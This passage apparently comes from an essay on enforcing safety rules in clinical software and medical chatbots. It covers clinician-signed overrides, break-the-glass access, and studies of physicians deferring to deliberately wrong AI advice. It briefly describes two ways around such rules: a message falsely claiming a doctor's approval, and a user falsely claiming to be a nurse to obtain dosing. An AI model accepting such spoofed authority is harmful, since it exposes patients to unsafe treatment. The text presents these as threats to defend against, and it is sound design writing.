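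The record may also be wrong. Clinicians often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Correcting the allergy entry is then better than overriding the rule, because the rule remains absolute and the next clinician won't get the same false alarm. The software should log the correction and require evidence for it, or changing the record will become another workaround.

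### The machine may not, but a clinician may

A common compromise is to forbid the machine from ever breaking the rule but let an authorised clinician do so. The enforcement layer then applies a rule like this:

```
Release the order only if:
  it breaks no rule, or
  a valid override exists for this patient, this order and this rule,
  signed by an authorised clinician and not yet used or expired
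```

This is still a hard constraint on the machine. A solver can check its logic, and an auditor can check that every forbidden order has a matching override, but neither can show that the clinician was right to override the rule.

The signature offers little protection unless the software verifies who gave it. Clinicians should have to confirm their identity when they sign, for example with a badge and a code, because someone else may be using a computer they left logged in. The software must also never treat a sentence in a message, such as "Dr Patel has approved this", as an override.

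A stated reason is useful only if someone can check it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". The software could check that this monitoring happens by ordering the test as part of the override and alerting someone if nobody takes the blood sample.

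Clinicians also need time to judge each case. The mental-health rule layer described earlier blocked 16 percent of replies to borderline questions after its revision. At that rate, 1,000 conversations a day would produce 160 cases for review, or eight hours of work at three minutes each. A nurse with 20 minutes to spare would have to approve most of them unread.

In an emergency, even three minutes may be too long. Many record systems have a "break the glass" function, which lets a clinician see restricted information immediately and flags the access for later review. An override can work the same way. The clinician confirms their identity and marks the order as an emergency, the software releases a single dose, and a second person reviews the decision within a day. Staff also need a way to get the drug if the software is down. In less urgent cases, the blocked order should stay open and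 the software should page the pharmacist, since in the warfarin trial a forgotten phone call could leave a patient untreated.

Somebody then has to read the override log. If reviewers find that most overrides of a rule were justified, the rule probably needs an exception, but changing the rule won't help if one clinician accounts for most of the unjustified overrides.

### When clinicians defer to the machine

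The compromise assumes that the clinician will judge independently, but when a learned model has proposed the forbidden treatment, the clinician may be reading the model's persuasive argument for it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Physicians who received correct recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than deference to bad advice.

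Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. Neither study asked clinicians to approve an exception to a safety rule, and a visible block might make them more careful.

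Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. An override screen could therefore show the rule and the patient's facts first, and reveal the model's reasons only after the clinician has made a decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, which would let a hospital count how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's output.

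### When no clinician is present

A chatbot that talks to patients at home usually has nobody to authorise an exception. It can't verify that a user is a nurse, and a person planning an overdose has a strong reason to claim to be one. The patient therefore can't have the authority to override a rule such as "never give a dose", and the company has to provide a clinician who does.

That clinician won't always be available. Suppose a parent asks at 2 a.m. how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. A chatbot that only refuses may leave the parent to guess. The designers could write a narrow exception that lets it repeat the dose printed on the packet for the child's age or weight. In other cases, it could direct the parent to a staffed telephone service. If a patient shows a sign of self-harm, the chatbot should give a crisis number at once, without waiting for a clinician's approval.

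Automated insulin works differently because patients already make their own dosing decisions. GlucOS never exceeds its clamp, but the patient can switch to manual dosing and take more. Patients know whether they have just eaten, which the software can only estimate, but low blood sugar can impair their judgement when they most need it.
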